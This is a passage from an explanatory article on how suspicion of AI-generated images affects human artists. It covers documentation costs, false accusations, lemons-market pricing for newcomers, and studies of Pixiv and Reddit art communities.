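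Suspicion may also discourage artists from trying new styles. Shen and colleagues point out that a sudden change can attract accusations, so artists may feel safer repeating what their followers recognise. This is an inference from interviews, and nobody has measured whether accused artists' styles become narrower.

Some clients now want pictures that look handmade. Nikki Scioscia, an illustrator also quoted by Creative Boom, said one client told her that its customers had to be able to see a human hand in the work. She went back to pencil, ink and paper, and enjoyed it more than trying to make her lines look perfect. But rough lines are weak evidence that a person made the work, since a generator can imitate them. Research cited in *Struggle Premium* suggests that drawing attention to the labour behind AI-assisted art does more to make it seem authentic than imperfections do.

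Artists also choose clients and tools based on their AI policies. One respondent to the Carnegie Mellon survey had stopped using Adobe's programs because they feared the company would train AI on clients' work. An artist with plenty of commissions can turn down a client who wants a generated picture redrawn, but one who needs the money may have to accept.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines how artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, responded when NovelAI launched its image generator. It compares illustrators who didn't use AI with comic artists, who faced less competition from it because early generators couldn't keep a character consistent from panel to panel. The launch cut illustrators' uploads by 10.1%, and by 14.3% among those who linked to commercial sites, such as paid subscription services. Their pictures also received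 fewer bookmarks.

The 15% of illustrators most exposed to AI avoided the tags that AI users favoured and drew characters from more franchises. They may be exploring new subjects even if they are nervous about new styles. Kim and colleagues attribute these changes to competition and lost attention. Suspicion may also have contributed, since viewers would probably be most wary where AI pictures were most common, but the study didn't measure suspicion.

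### Who bears the cost

Artists who charge little lose the largest share of their income to record-keeping, because documenting a £60 portrait takes many of the same steps as documenting a £3,000 cover. McLennan calls the demand for documentation an "uneven and time-consuming tax".

Artists whose style resembles AI output repeatedly have to answer false suspicions. Suppose clients wrongly suspect 2% of an ordinary artist's pictures but 20% of those by someone who paints very smooth skin and glossy armour. Over 50 commissions, the first artist would face about one false suspicion and the second about ten. Convincing one client wouldn't help the second artist much with the next, because the style that raised the suspicion would be the same.

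Successful artists attract suspicion too. Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, studied 57 art communities on Reddit up to the end of 2023. Posts that drew accusations of AI use generally had more votes and comments than others, perhaps just because more people saw them. The researchers didn't check whether the accusations were true. Openly declared and suspected AI posts together made up under 0.5% of image posts in 2022 and 2023, but the accusations became harsher. In communities without a rule on AI, the share of accusing comments with a negative tone rose from 28% to 51% during 2023, compared with a rise from 39% to 42% in communities that banned AI.

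Newcomers lack the earlier work and loyal clients that support a popular artist. They are also more likely to post AI art. In the Reddit communities that banned it, newcomers made 6.7% of all image posts but 25% of those openly labelled as AI. Clients therefore have some reason to be more careful with new accounts, even though most newcomers posted no AI art.

In the lemons example, a client would pay an established artist up to £191 if she sees a 5% risk of AI, but would pay a newcomer only £128 if she sees a 40% risk. That is £22 less than the newcomer needs. The newcomer could work at a loss until she has some reviews, but an unusually low price may look like another sign of AI. Shen and colleagues found that live drawing bets also put newcomers at a disadvantage.

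Fewer people may be starting out as artists as a result. Matatov and colleagues cite a study of Pixiv in which the number of new creators posting human-made work fell by 4.3% after AI art arrived. An illustrator in the Carnegie Mellon survey described younger artists giving up because they saw no future in art. Neither source separates the fear of false accusations from the fear of competing with AI, and a beginner deciding whether to take commissions may well feel both.
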